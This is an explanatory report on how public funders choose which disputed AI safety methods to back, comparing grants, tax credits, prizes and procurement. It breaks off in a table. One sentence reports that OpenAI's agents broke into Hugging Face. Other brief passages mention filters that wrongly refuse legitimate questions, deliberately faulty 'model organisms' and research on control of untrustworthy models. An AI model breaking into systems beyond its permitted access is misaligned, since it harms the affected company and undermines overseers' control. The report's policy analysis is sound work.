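# How public funders decide which disputed AI safety methods to support

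## What public support for AI safety is, and why some methods are disputed

Public support for AI safety is the money, computing time and tax relief that governments give, often together with charities and companies, to work meant to keep AI systems from causing harm. This work ranges from testing finished models for dangerous abilities to mathematical research not aimed at any product. Much of it relies on disputed methods, which are safety techniques that experts disagree about. They may disagree about whether a method works, what it costs, or whether its side effects outweigh its benefits. Funders can rarely wait for experts to agree before deciding which methods to support.

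An official might have £1 million and three bids that each need all of it. A university group wants to interpret a model's internals, which means using the numbers inside a neural network to work out what it is computing and whether it contains a fault that its answers do not show. A company wants to build filters, which are programs that check each request to a chatbot and block those that ask for help with weapons. A team of mathematicians wants to prove properties of software, for example that a power grid's controller will stay within set limits whatever instruction an AI system sends it. Each bid has reputable supporters and doubters, and the doubters object to different things.

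Real funders receive similar bids. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, pays teams in formal verification (the mathematicians' field) through its Safeguarded AI programme, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models, runs a Challenge Fund that covers work on protecting AI systems from people who try to bypass their safeguards, according to AISI's *Grants*.

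### Why developers pay for too little safety work

A public good is something people can use without leaving less for others, and that is hard to stop others from using. A published safety technique comes close. Suppose a technique costs £10 million to develop and saves its developer £4 million in accidents and lost customers. Five rivals copy it and save £3 million each, and people who don't use any of these companies' products avoid £20 million of harm. The total benefit would be £39 million, but the developer would lose £6 million, so it doesn't develop the technique. A public contribution of slightly more than £6 million would give it a financial reason to do so.

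The case for public funding would fail if the technique were worth £12 million to the developer, because the firm would then pay for it anyway and public money would add nothing. Safety work that would not have happened without public support is called additionality. In the terms of its Challenge Fund, AISI asks for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding".

The market underfunds some safety methods more than others. A company can advertise a good filter to banks and hospitals, so it recovers a fair part of the filter's cost. It recovers very little from a theorem about how networks learn, which may matter in ten years and is free for competitors to read. The public-good argument is therefore strongest for work furthest from any product, where the evidence that a method works also tends to be weakest. A government that follows this argument will fund many disputed methods.

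OpenAI gave a version of this reasoning when it funded outside research. In a statement reported in Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, the company said that frontier developers are best placed to do research that needs large-scale computing and advanced models. It added that outside teams can pursue ideas that "may not align neatly with any one organisation's roadmap", including research that would still matter if today's dominant methods stopped improving with scale. OpenAI has an obvious interest in others sharing the cost, but by admitting that its own plans leave useful work undone, it concedes the main premise of the case for subsidy.

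Governments also cite a general return on research. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology says in its budget plans (DSIT (2025)) that each pound of public research money leads to £2 of extra private research investment, on average, and £8 of net benefit in the long run. That average covers all kinds of public research, and the department is describing the value of its own budget. The figures support funding research in general, but they don't help an official choose among the three bids.

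Countries have the same incentive to let others pay, since a technique that British taxpayers finance protects Canadians too. One answer is to pool the money. This also works for rival companies, because if several of them pay into one fund, none has to pay alone for work that the others copy.

### The forms that support takes

A subsidy is any public contribution that lowers the cost of an activity for the people who carry it out. A grant is money for proposed work. The funder judges the proposal beforehand and does not expect the money back. A tax credit is subtracted from the tax a firm owes, whereas a deduction or exemption only lowers the income that the state taxes. Tax credits for AI safety have so far only been proposed. A prize goes to whoever is first or best at achieving a result that the funder described in advance. In procurement, the government orders a product, or the development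 of one, and pays for delivery.

Grants and prizes place the risk of failure on different people. Under a grant, the public pays even if the research finds nothing, although the funder can reduce this risk. AISI, for example, pays its Challenge Fund grants of £50,000 to £200,000 monthly in arrears, and only after reports on agreed milestones. In exceptional cases it pays in advance. Under a prize, the losing teams bear their own costs.

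The package that the British finance minister announced in autumn 2026 includes several of these forms of support. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) lists a £15 million AI Challenge Prize, with a first award for health, and a further £60 million for a procurement scheme whose subjects include AI security and assurance. It also lists support in kind, with OpenAI and Anthropic to give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for the use of their models. Companies also run smaller credit schemes of their own. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for the company's product Tinker. Credits are worth rather less than the same amount of cash, because they cost the giver less than their list price and commit the recipient to the giver's product.

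### What the experts disagree about

Some disputes are about whether a method works. For example, researchers disagree on whether reading a model's internals can expose a hidden fault that ordinary testing would miss. To test this, one team can plant a fault in a model, a second can look for it by reading the model's internals, and a third can look for it with ordinary tests for the same amount of time. If the second team does no better than the third, the method has failed at that task.

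Other disputes concern capability spillover, the extent to which safety work also makes AI systems more capable in general. For example, a training technique that makes models more predictable may also make them cheaper to train. A planted fault cannot test for this. Evaluators instead need to compare the safety and general ability of two models trained with the same computing power, one with the technique and one without. A large gain in general ability weakens the case for subsidy, because it gives developers a commercial reason to adopt the technique. It may also mean that the technique hastens the dangers it is supposed to reduce.

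A method can also work and leave capabilities unchanged, yet damage something else that people value. A filter that blocks questions about pathogens will also block some nurses' legitimate questions. Filters reduce privacy because they scan what users write. They also protect only models that stay on the developer's servers, since anyone who downloads a model's weights (the numbers that make it up) can run it without the filter. A funder who backs filters is therefore taking a position on whether developers should release weights, perhaps without meaning to.

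Measurement can settle only part of such conflicts. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them dangerous, and a filter blocks 95 of the dangerous requests and one in a hundred of the harmless ones. The filter would then block about 10,000 harmless requests. Two experts can accept these invented figures and still disagree about whether to install it, because they differ on how to weigh refusing a nurse against refusing a poisoner. More data on the catch rate will not resolve that disagreement, so somebody with the authority to make the judgement has to make it.

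"Disputed" is therefore a poor category for sorting bids. If the doubt is about whether a method works, a modest grant can pay for the experiment that settles it, and little money is lost if the method fails. But when the doubt is about spillover or harm to another goal, a successful project makes the problem larger, because developers adopt what works. An official who treats all three doubts alike may ask the filter company for more proof that its filter works, and get it, without learning whether the filter is worth having.

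One project can raise more than one doubt. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* includes a grant to Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford for work on optimisers, the procedures that adjust a model's internal numbers during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but researchers cannot easily predict which of many possible solutions the training will settle on. Silverstein and G. Bruno De Luca developed an alternative, Energy Conserving Descent, whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. The first doubt is whether the method works, so the Stanford team will examine whether this predictability gives practical control, such as steering training towards aligned solutions, meaning models that do what their makers intend. The team will also test whether a related change to the model's architecture speeds up training and improves performance.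 This raises a second doubt, because every developer would want those gains, including one with no interest in safety. AISI mentions the possible speed-up without treating it as a drawback.

One funder, Thinking Machines Lab, has turned worry about spillover into a research question. The skills that let a model find and repair software weaknesses also help attackers exploit unrepaired ones. The company hypothesises that this overlap is only partial, because detecting attacks and hardening systems may favour defenders, while exploitation and evasion may favour attackers. It invites researchers to try to train the defensive skills while improving the offensive ones as little as possible. If they succeed, the spillover objection will be much weaker in this field, but if they fail, funders of AI cyber defence will have to assume that they are also paying for some offence.

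Of the three bids, the main doubt about interpretability is whether it works, and the main doubt about filters is how much they reduce usefulness, privacy and openness. In formal verification, everyone accepts a valid proof, but people disagree about whether anyone can define "safe" precisely enough to prove it for a system that deals with the open world.

### How much money there is in late 2026

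AISI launched the UK-led Alignment Project, a pooled fund for alignment research, in July 2025 with over £15 million. By February 2026 new partners had brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and AISI had selected 60 projects from more than 800 applications, an average of £450,000 per project. DSIT's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists the other contributors, among them Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Canadian and Australian public bodies, and philanthropies such as Schmidt Sciences. Direct competitors are therefore paying into the same fund, as they should if the public-good argument is right.

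DSIT and AISI both promised a second round for summer 2026. AISI now tells applicants in *The Alignment Project* that it is unlikely to run a similar programme this year, though it expects to offer other academic grants. So far, the roughly 740 teams rejected in the first round have had no second round to apply to.

The testing institutes have steadier budgets. They examine companies' models as well as doing research, so their totals overstate what they spend on new methods. DSIT allotted AISI £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from then until 2029/30, enough to maintain current operations. The autumn 2026 Budget added £120 million over a period HM Treasury does not specify. If spread over the three full financial years left in the plan, this would raise the annual budget from £60 million to £100 million. techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), a summary by the industry's trade association,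 counts more than £415 million for AI security in the same package, but everything beyond the £120 million goes to biosecurity and cyber defence.

The American counterpart, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (until recently the Center for AI Standards and Innovation), is far smaller. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British figure according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). In July, Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reported a smaller gap, with the British body having almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff. The DSIT table fits the Associated Press ratio, since £60 million is roughly $80 million. FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* reports that the centre's allocation has not changed for three fiscal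 years. A bill in Congress would double it to $20 million, but the bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, thinks the centre will need nearer $100 million. Associated Press also reports that the centre has stopped publishing its research, which deprives other funders of evidence they could have used for free.

In October 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA pledged computing time that it values at $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Most of it will go to the wider research community and a share to three named groups. Suppliers and commercial terms are still to be agreed. NVIDIA says the computing time will be dedicated to safety and security research, but two of the groups have wider aims, which makes it hard to keep safety and capability apart. The Oxford-led BOLD laboratory works on helping AI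 systems learn and adapt, and SOFAIR, led by University College London, works on new open-source architectures.

For comparison, the AZB's *UK Announces £600 Million AI Security and Biosecurity Funding Package* puts the operating expenses of Anthropic, an AI developer, at more than $12 billion last year. The site gives no source for the figure, which covers everything the company does and not only safety, so it is useful only for comparing orders of magnitude. The table lists it alongside the main sums, converted at $1.33 to the pound.

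| Support | Amount | In dollars | Equivalent in Anthropic's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, first round (one-off) | £27m | $36m | about 26 hours |
| AISI, 2026/27, before the new money | £60m | $80m | about 2.4 days |
| US testing centre, per year | $10m | $10m | about 7 hours |
| NVIDIA's pledge, per year, in computing | $50m | $50m | about 1.5 days |

Together the four come to less than 1.5 per cent of one developer's annual expenses. Sums this small cannot pay for experiments on the scale of a leading laboratory's, which helps explain why funders accept computing time and credits from the companies whose products the research examines.

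Private philanthropy could change the proportions. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, describes a $36 million grant from the foundation Coefficient Giving to Redwood Research, equal to the whole first round of the Alignment Project. Redwood is a non-profit that OpenAI brought in to investigate its own agents after they broke into the AI company Hugging Face. The foundation's chief executive, Alexander Berger, projects that AI fortunes will add roughly $40 billion a year to American giving for all causes if Anthropic and OpenAI go public as planned. Stan cautions that money for independent scrutiny of the leading developers would then rise and fall with their share prices.

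## Deciding whether to pay, and in what form

Public budgets for AI safety are so small next to developers' own spending that funders can't afford to pay for work the developers would do anyway. Officials therefore first need to check a bid for additionality, which means finding out whether the applicant would do the work without the money and whether somebody else would. AISI asks applicants to its Challenge Fund the first question. The second matters because a university group may be unable to start its interpretability project without a grant even though a company is about to publish much the same result.

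### What developers already pay for

To find out what the leading developers were already doing, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. They sorted the papers into nine approaches and added two approaches on which they found no company papers. Companies don't publish all their research, so Delaney et al. also asked whether each approach would improve a company's reputation, help it comply with regulation, or make its products more useful. The table summarizes their answers.

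| Approach | Papers | Companies' own reasons to pay |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback (better use of people's ratings in training) | 31 | Strong: makes chatbots more helpful and less offensive |
| Mechanistic interpretability (reading a model's internals) | 19 | Moderate: attracts researchers and may help improve models |
| Robustness (coping with unusual or hostile inputs) | 10 | Strong: opens up uses such as surgery and driving |
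| Safety evaluations (testing for dangerous properties) | 9 | Strong: satisfies regulators |
| Power-seeking (measuring and reducing a model's pursuit of resources) | 3 | Weak: limits may make agents less useful |
| Honest AI (models that report what they believe) | 3 | Strong if it works: fewer false answers |
| Safety by design (alternatives to today's technology, some with proofs) | 2 | Weak: no benefit to current products |
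| Unlearning (removing dangerous knowledge) | 2 | Moderate: helps with privacy law |
| Model organisms (small models with deliberate faults, for study) | 1 | Weak: may invite regulation and lawsuits |
| Multi-agent safety (risks when AI systems interact) | 0 | Mixed: useful for agents, but blame is hard to assign |
| Control (limiting the harm an untrustworthy model can do) | 0 | Weak: mainly lets companies deploy models they don't trust |

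The label "safety" is of little help to a funder judging whether work would happen without public money. Researchers first developed training on human feedback for safety, but it then made chatbots far more pleasant to use, so a subsidy for it today would mostly pay for product development.

Delaney and colleagues expected model organisms, multi-agent safety and safety by design to progress slowly without outside money. A company that builds a deceptive model to study it may alarm its customers, and a court may later treat the study as proof that the company knew of a danger. When systems from several companies cause harm together, no single company takes the blame, so none has much reason to prevent it. Safety by design would require developers to give up the technology that earns their income. The mathematicians' bid is for safety by design, so it passes the additionality test with respect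 to company funding. It may duplicate other public spending, however, because ARIA had already put £59 million into the same field.

These counts end in July 2024 and leave out work that companies never published, as well as papers whose first author worked elsewhere. DeepMind, for example, had published on how AI agents cooperate, yet the count for multi-agent safety is zero. Incentives have also changed. Delaney and colleagues predicted that companies would take up control if outsiders showed that it was promising. OpenAI has since brought in Redwood Research, whose staff wrote the paper that introduced control, to investigate OpenAI's agents. A funder would do better to ask the three questions about incentives again in each round than to rely on the 2024 percentages.

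Safety evaluations are an exception to the rule that public money should avoid what companies already fund. Companies have good reasons to write tests, but equally good reasons to make them ones their own models will pass. An outside evaluator who depends on their fees has a milder form of the same conflict of interest. Public money can pay for independence, which companies cannot supply themselves. Delaney and colleagues therefore thought public support for evaluations might be worthwhile however much companies spend on them.

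Insurers are another possible source of private money. An insurer that covers AI accidents has a reason to fund prevention, because fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But it needs a record of claims to know whether a method reduces them, and early, speculative methods have none. The research may also take ten years, while policies tend to run for about one. Rival insurers would benefit from a published method without having paid for it. And an insurer gains nothing from preventing a catastrophe so large that it could never have paid the claims. Insurers may well offer lower premiums to customers who use a tested filter, but they are unlikely to fund early mathematical research.

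### How much new work a public dollar buys

Suppose a developer would spend $32 million a year on safety research without support, and a 25 per cent tax credit persuades it to spend $40 million. The credit's additionality is the $8 million increase. If the credit covers all $40 million, the government gives up $10 million in tax, and each public dollar buys 80 cents' worth of new research. If it covers only the increase, the government gives up $2 million, and each public dollar buys four dollars' worth. The developer has the same incentive in both cases, because each extra dollar of research costs it 75 cents.

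The broad credit's effect depends on how strongly developers respond to lower costs. Economists measure this as an elasticity, the percentage change in spending for each one per cent change in cost. The Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026) reports that older studies found an elasticity of about 1 and recent ones between 2 and 4. The example assumes an elasticity of 1, since a 25 per cent fall in cost raises spending by 25 per cent, so the credit would do better under the more recent estimates.

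| Elasticity | New research | Cost of credit on all spending | New research per public dollar | Cost of credit on the increase only | New research per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8m | $10m | $0.80 | $2m | $4 |
| 2 | $16m | $12m | $1.33 | $4m | $4 |
| 4 | $32m | $16m | $2.00 | $8m | $4 |

The elasticities are for business research in general. Nobody has measured one for AI safety research, because no credit for it exists. Developers may respond less to such a credit if few people can do the work. Some of the measured response may also come from firms relabelling other spending as research.

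A credit with a ratio below one can still have value. The $10 million passes from taxpayers to shareholders, so it is not lost to society, and the $8 million of research may be worth far more than it cost. The Congressional Research Service notes that most estimates put society's return on research at two to four times the company's. But a funder with a fixed budget has to compare the credit with its alternatives, and $10 million in grants could have bought up to $10 million of new research.

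A percentage credit also changes only those decisions that were already close. The technique in the earlier example cost its developer £10 million and was worth £4 million to it. A 25 per cent credit would pay £2.5 million and leave a loss of £3.5 million, so the developer would still decline; it would need a 60 per cent credit to break even. At 25 per cent, the credit changes the decision only for £10 million projects worth between £7.5 million and £10 million to the company, which tend to be those nearest to a product. A credit therefore does least for the work with the strongest public-good case for funding, whereas a grant can cover the whole cost.

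Paying only for increases is also harder than the example suggests. Nobody can observe what a company would have spent without the credit, so governments use a baseline taken from its past spending. The US research credit has used such baselines, and the Congressional Research Service concludes that the approach "has not been successful". The more popular version of the credit pays 14 per cent of whatever exceeds half the company's average research spending over the previous three years. An extra dollar spent today earns 14 cents, but it also raises the baseline by a sixth of a dollar in each of the next three years, which reduces later credits by about 7 cents in total. Because those losses come later, the Service puts the effective rate at about 8 per cent. A company whose spending never changes still receives a credit worth 7 per cent of its total research spending. The credit therefore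 rewards existing spending almost as generously as new spending, and the Service finds it no more efficient than a flat credit on all research spending.

### The proposal from Americans for Responsible Innovation

In March 2025 Americans for Responsible Innovation, a technology advocacy group, proposed a tax credit specifically for safety in *AI Security Tax Incentive*. A developer could claim 25 per cent of its qualifying investment in research in any of eight areas: governance, security against attack, safety (meaning robustness and fail-safes), bias and fairness, alignment, transparency, data privacy, and collaboration between people and AI. The credit would expire after ten years, partly so that Congress would review whether it had worked.

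Claimants would have to spend more on this research than they did the year before, publish their findings except for material that is too sensitive, and maintain a public framework for managing risk. The framework would cover matters such as how they assess dangers, respond to incidents and keep people in charge. Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives*, the group's longer explanation, adds that the framework should state what the company will do if a model crosses a dangerous threshold. The Treasury and the tax service would run the scheme and could consult the standards institute NIST and the Federal Trade Commission.

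The publication condition does the most for additionality. A company that has to publish gives up some of its advantage over rivals, and the public gets something it can use. The condition also makes the credit less attractive, since a company will ignore a 25 per cent discount on work whose secrecy is worth more than that. The framework condition adds less because, according to Haykel, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already had such frameworks, and they are likely to be among the largest claimants. The breadth of the eight areas reduces additionality. Training on human feedback, for example, would presumably count as alignment, although companies have good reason to pay for it themselves.

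The spending condition has a more serious fault. In Haykel's worked example, a developer that meets it gets 25 per cent of all its qualifying investment, not just the increase, although he says the condition ensures that the credit rewards new investment "rather than subsidizing existing investments". A company that spent $40 million last year would get nothing for spending the same this year, but $10 million for spending one dollar more. By adding a dollar every year, it could collect about $100 million over the credit's ten-year life for a total of $55 in extra research. A company that doubles in size every year would qualify without any special effort, because its safety spending would rise with the rest of its budget.

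The condition also discourages one-off projects, although the credit is meant to encourage safety research. If the same company runs a large experiment that raises its spending to $60 million for a single year, it receives $15 million that year. The next year it returns to $40 million, falls below the new baseline and receives nothing. In the third year it spends a dollar more and receives $10 million. It has then received $25 million over three years, against $30 million if it had never run the experiment, so the $20 million experiment has cost it $25 million.

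Limiting the credit to the increase over last year would remove the cliff but leave the moving baseline. A temporary extra dollar of spending would earn the company 25 cents this year and, by raising the baseline, cost it 25 cents next year. A fixed baseline avoids this but goes out of date. For fast-growing companies, it would make more sense to compare safety's share of all research spending with its share before the credit began, though that gives companies a stronger motive to stretch the definition of safety.

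Haykel also leaves the size of the benefit unclear. His imaginary developer has $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, and he describes a quarter of the research spending, $10 million, as the "tax-exempt portion" of its income. At the US corporate tax rate of 21 per cent, exempting $10 million of income saves $2.1 million, while a true credit would save $10 million. An exemption would therefore be worth 5.25 per cent of the research spending, less than the general research credit already gives. Any bill would have to settle this first, since the two readings differ almost fivefold in cost and effect.

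Axios reported that the group would press Republicans to put the credit into the large budget bill of 2025, reasoning that Republicans had almost no interest in new AI regulation but might accept an incentive. The resulting law again let companies deduct research costs immediately, which benefits research of every kind. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service listed four credits within the federal research credit, none of them for AI safety. There is also reason to doubt that the expiry clause would hold. According to the Service's history of the research credit, Congress created it in 1981 as a temporary measure due to end after 1985, and made it permanent in 2015.

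### Racing to Safety and the orphan drug precedent

The legal scholars Mirit Eyal-Cohen and Yonathan Arbel make a more ambitious proposal in *Racing to Safety* (SMU Law Review, 2026). They start from the claim that AI companies invest tens to hundreds of times more in making systems powerful than in making them safe. Rules that force companies to bear the risks they create face a political obstacle in the United States, where many see them as a handicap in a race with China. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel argue that tax incentives can make safety research profitable without making capability research unprofitable.

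Their scheme has three parts: a credit for safety research, an incentive for customers who buy secure AI products, and the recapture of tax benefits from unsafe developers to pay for public safety work. The abstract of a 2025 draft, reprinted in TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025), also proposed escalating tax penalties for companies that failed to comply. The published abstract no longer mentions them. Without penalties, the scheme is easier to pass, but a developer that never claims a credit would lose no tax benefits by being unsafe. Penalties would have had problems too. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) lists measurement and leakage among the pitfalls of taxing AI's harms. Leakage means that the taxed activity moves elsewhere.

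The research credit would cover spending such as staff training in secure design, alignment research, testing against attacks, and interpretability, according to Doron Narotzki, a tax scholar who reviewed the draft. The draft also suggested faster deductions for safety spending, but these would now add little because American companies can already deduct all domestic research spending immediately. According to Narotzki, the draft concedes that no accepted measure of safety exists and that tax officials may lack the expertise to judge claims. It therefore proposes starting with broad categories of spending that officials can verify and refining them later. But companies' own reasons to spend are strongest in these broad categories, so the credit's additionality would be lowest in its first years.

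The buyer credit subsidizes products, as a tax break for efficient refrigerators does. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, gives the example of a 10 per cent credit per token (the unit of text by which suppliers bill for AI use) for customers of certified services. Foreign suppliers would also have a reason to qualify, since they would need the certificate to match the price. The cost of the credit depends on how much certified AI people buy. If customers spend $20 billion a year on certified services, the credit costs $2 billion, whether the suppliers spent $1 billion or $10 million on qualifying. If every large supplier qualifies, none has a price advantage over the others, and the government is simply making AI cheaper. The certificate also has to be a reliable sign of safety. Arbel would start with common-sense requirements and update them once or twice a year.

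The main precedent for the research credit is the American Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gives companies a tax credit for clinical trials of medicines for rare diseases. Arbel argues that drug companies were already rich, so the credit worked by changing where they spent their next dollar. He thinks AI developers have the same allocation problem. OpenAI promised a safety team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured at the time, and by his account the team got 1 to 2 per cent.

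If a cluster of chips costs a company the same whichever team uses it, a 25 per cent safety credit would move it from capabilities to safety only when the expected gain from capabilities exceeds that from safety by less than a quarter of the cluster's cost. In a race for the best model, the difference may be much greater. The credit would also have to cover computing. The existing research credit covers some rented computers, and OpenAI has called for a more generous rule, which Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI’s Call for Modernized R&D Credit Rule Makes Perfect Sense* supports. Such a rule would lower the cost of safety and capability experiments alike, so it would not move any chips between them.

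Arbel points to the hundreds of orphan drugs approved since the Act. Figures from Knowledge Ecology International (KEI 2026), a group that campaigns on drug prices, confirm the growth but don't show that the credit caused it. Drugs with orphan status made up 7 per cent of new American drug approvals in 2000, 42 per cent in the 2010s and 53 per cent from 2020 to 2025. The credit was highest, at 50 per cent of trial costs, when orphan drugs were still a small share of approvals. Congress halved it from 2018, and the share continued to rise. Some of the later drugs will have begun their trials under the old rate, since a typical drug approved in the 2020s had received orphan status six years earlier. Even so, the credit can't be the whole explanation. The Act also gives companies seven years without competition from the same drug for the same disease, and prices for rare-disease drugs have little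 to do with the incentive companies needed.

The US Treasury estimates that the credit cost $14.7 billion between 2018 and 2025. KEI divides this by the 209 drugs first approved as orphan products in those years and gets about $70 million per drug. That would be the cost per additional drug only if none of the 209 would have existed without the credit. If companies would have developed half of them anyway, each additional drug cost $141 million. If they would have developed nine in ten anyway, each cost $704 million.

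Sales figures offer some evidence that companies would have developed many orphan drugs for ordinary profit alone. Endpoints News' *When orphan drugs are blockbusters* reports a study of 315 drugs from 2008 to 2016. The 83 first approved for rare conditions had median sales of $719 million over five years, against $812 million for the rest. However, the comparison leaves out drugs that failed, and a company deciding whether to begin a trial doesn't know whether its drug will fail. One Percent Steps' *Reforming the Orphan Drug Act* (2021) addresses this uncertainty by proposing that companies repay credits for drugs that turn out to earn enough to have been worth developing without them. Eyal (2026), the same scholar under a shorter surname, lists an unfinished article called *Clawing Back the Orphan Drug Windfall* in her curriculum vitae, so she seems aware of the difficulty.

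The orphan drug tax credit is a weaker precedent for AI than the approval figures suggest. It applies to trials of a drug with official rare-disease status, between the day the regulator grants that status and the day it approves the drug. Tax officials therefore have a dated list of projects to check, and safety research has no comparable list. An orphan drug also earns money once it reaches the market, whereas a published safety method earns its developer little, and the developer must still pay three quarters of the cost.

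### How a credit reaches a company with no profits

A tax credit lowers a tax bill, so a developer that is losing money gets no immediate benefit from it. According to the Congressional Research Service, a company can use business credits against roughly three quarters of its income tax, and can carry the unused part back one year or forward for up to 20. To a company that discounts future money at 10 per cent a year, a $10 million credit that it cannot use for eight years is worth about $4.7 million today. Young firms with receipts of no more than $5 million can instead use up to $500,000 a year of research credit against payroll tax, which helps a start-up that sells filters but not a large developer with heavy losses.

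Haykel suggests in a footnote that the credit could be refundable, transferable or tradeable for such developers. With a refundable credit, the government pays the company in cash for any part of the credit that exceeds its tax bill. With a transferable credit, the company sells the credit to a profitable one. If a $10 million credit sells for $9 million, the buyer keeps $1 million of public support without doing any safety research. A refundable credit avoids that waste and is much like a grant, except that nobody reviews the project before the work begins.

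Universities and charities do much of the research that companies neglect, but they generally pay no income tax on it, so an ordinary credit would not help them either. Large corporations would probably benefit most, judging by past claims for the general research credit. In 2013, the latest year with such data, corporations with receipts of $250 million or more made 14 per cent of the claims and received 85 per cent of the money.

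### Who judges, when, and who pays for failure

The forms of support differ in who decides that a project qualifies, when they decide, and who loses if the work comes to nothing.

| Form | Who judges, and when | Who bears the cost of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Grant | The funder's reviewers, before the work | The public, up to the last payment |
| Computing time | The funder or supplier, before the work | Whoever provides the computing; researchers lose their time |
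| Tax credit | The company when it spends; tax officials may check later | Company and public (75 to 25 at a 25 per cent rate) |
| Prize | The funder sets the target first; judges assess results afterwards | The competitors |
| Purchase commitment | The buyer sets requirements first and checks the product on delivery | The supplier |
| Matched funding | Donors, when they give; the funder sets who may take part | Donors and public, in proportion to what each gave |

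Grants also give a government more control over the total cost than tax credits do. A grant programme stops when its budget runs out, while a tax credit costs whatever companies can validly claim. Congress's tax estimators expect the general research credit to cost $188.9 billion over five years. A small safety credit would cost far less, but no minister or official could say in advance how much less unless the law capped it.

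Under a purchase commitment, a government promises to buy a product that doesn't yet exist if someone makes one that meets its requirements. Arbel cites the American programme that used federal buying power to speed up Covid-19 vaccines. He proposes an "AI Safety Charter" that would give companies with good safety records priority in government contracts, quicker security clearance and simpler compliance. The first two could be valuable rewards at little public cost. Simpler compliance is more doubtful, because it treats a company's past conduct as a reason to scrutinise it less.

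Arbel also suggests that patent holders should license safety techniques to anyone at modest, regulated royalties. In the earlier example, a royalty of slightly over £1.2 million from each of the five rivals would cover the developer's £6 million loss without any public money. This works when other companies profit from the technique, but not when most of the benefit goes to the public. Royalties also can't fund work that can't be patented, such as a theorem about how networks learn.

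Honours can cost even less. Arbel wants a presidential medal for AI safety, modelled on an American quality award that carries no money. According to a study commissioned by NIST, that award's benefits exceed its costs by about 820 to 1. He also mentions a workplace safety scheme whose members have about half the usual injury rates for their industries. This is weak evidence of the scheme's effect, since safe workplaces are the most likely to join. But a medal costs so little that it would be worthwhile even if it changed very few decisions.

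Matched funding lets other people choose the projects. In the simplest version, the government adds a pound for every pound that a donor gives. The donor's money counts as additional only if the donor would not have given it anyway, and the same question hangs over OpenAI's £5.6 million contribution to the Alignment Project. Quadratic funding is a variant that favours projects with many supporters. The organiser takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots together and squares the sum to get the project's total funding:

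total = (√c₁ + √c₂ + … + √cₙ)²

If a hundred people give £100 each, they contribute £10,000. The square root of each gift is 10, and the roots add up to 1,000. Squaring that sum gives the project's total, £1 million, of which the matching fund supplies £990,000. A single donor who gives £10,000 gets no match, because squaring the root of one gift returns the original amount. Real funds scale matches down to fit their budgets. The formula's main weakness is fraud. The single donor could open a hundred accounts, give £100 from each and claim the same £990,000, so the organiser must verify who is giving.

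KEI describes proposals from the early 2000s for funding drug research that would have required employers to contribute but let them choose among competing non-profit funds, which the government would approve and audit. Supporters designed this for early-stage research, where a single funder would have no measure or consensus to guide its choice of projects. Disputed safety methods present much the same problem. A levy on developers would stop them waiting for one another to pay, and they could choose among funds with different scientific views. But they would probably choose funds that supported work useful to themselves. In a similar case of self-interest, according to KEI, Bristol-Myers Squibb promoted a compulsory contribution to research in 1997 as part of a bid to extend its exclusive rights over a cancer drug.

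### Matching the form to the dispute

Modest grants suit methods that may not work, and milestones let the funder stop if early results are poor. Interpretability is a good candidate for university grants because, as Delaney and colleagues point out, researchers can improve its techniques without the largest models. Once a funder can write down a clear test, it can offer a prize. For interpretability, it could pay the first team to find a set of planted faults. A Google DeepMind competition for unlearning techniques drew entries from more than a thousand teams, so prizes can attract wide interest in safety problems. Prizes suit problems that are cheap to attempt and have a recognisable solution. They are a poor fit for ten years of mathematical research with an uncertain goal, because few teams could afford to lose.

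Some safety methods may also make AI more capable. Measuring this spillover requires training two models, which many university groups can't afford. A funder can offer them computing time on condition that they report results for both safety and general ability. A tax credit is the wrong form of support for these methods, because companies will claim it most readily for techniques that improve their products, and tax officials can't tell when a safety project has doubled as capability research.

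More research money doesn't resolve the main objections to filters, so procurement suits them better. A health service that buys a filter for its own staff can set a limit on how many legitimate questions it blocks, write that limit into the contract and refuse a product that exceeds it. Wrong refusals then harm the service's own employees and patients, and it will hear from them. A general subsidy would spread the same filter to services where nobody has decided how many blocked questions are acceptable.

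Quadratic funding gives officials a rough measure of how many people care about a problem, which is relevant when the dispute is over values. It is a poor guide to whether a proof technique or a method for interpreting neural networks will work. The speculative methods that companies neglect often have only a handful of qualified supporters, so a formula that rewards broad support would leave them with almost nothing. A grant remains the most suitable form of funding for these methods, even though it places nearly all the risk on the public and requires someone to choose among experts who disagree.

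## Defining which work counts as safety work

A funder can decide which work counts as safety work in three main ways. A topic list names the eligible fields, such as interpretability or robustness. A purpose test admits projects that aim to reduce harm from AI. A differential test admits projects that would improve safety by more than they improve general capability. This last test applies the principle of differential technology development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2002. He argued that since societies can rarely stop a dangerous technology altogether, they should try to get the protective ones first.

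| Test | What an applicant must show | Who can check | What it wrongly admits | What it wrongly rejects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic list | That the project belongs to a named field | A grants officer or tax official | Capability research in a named field | Safety work in fields nobody has listed yet |
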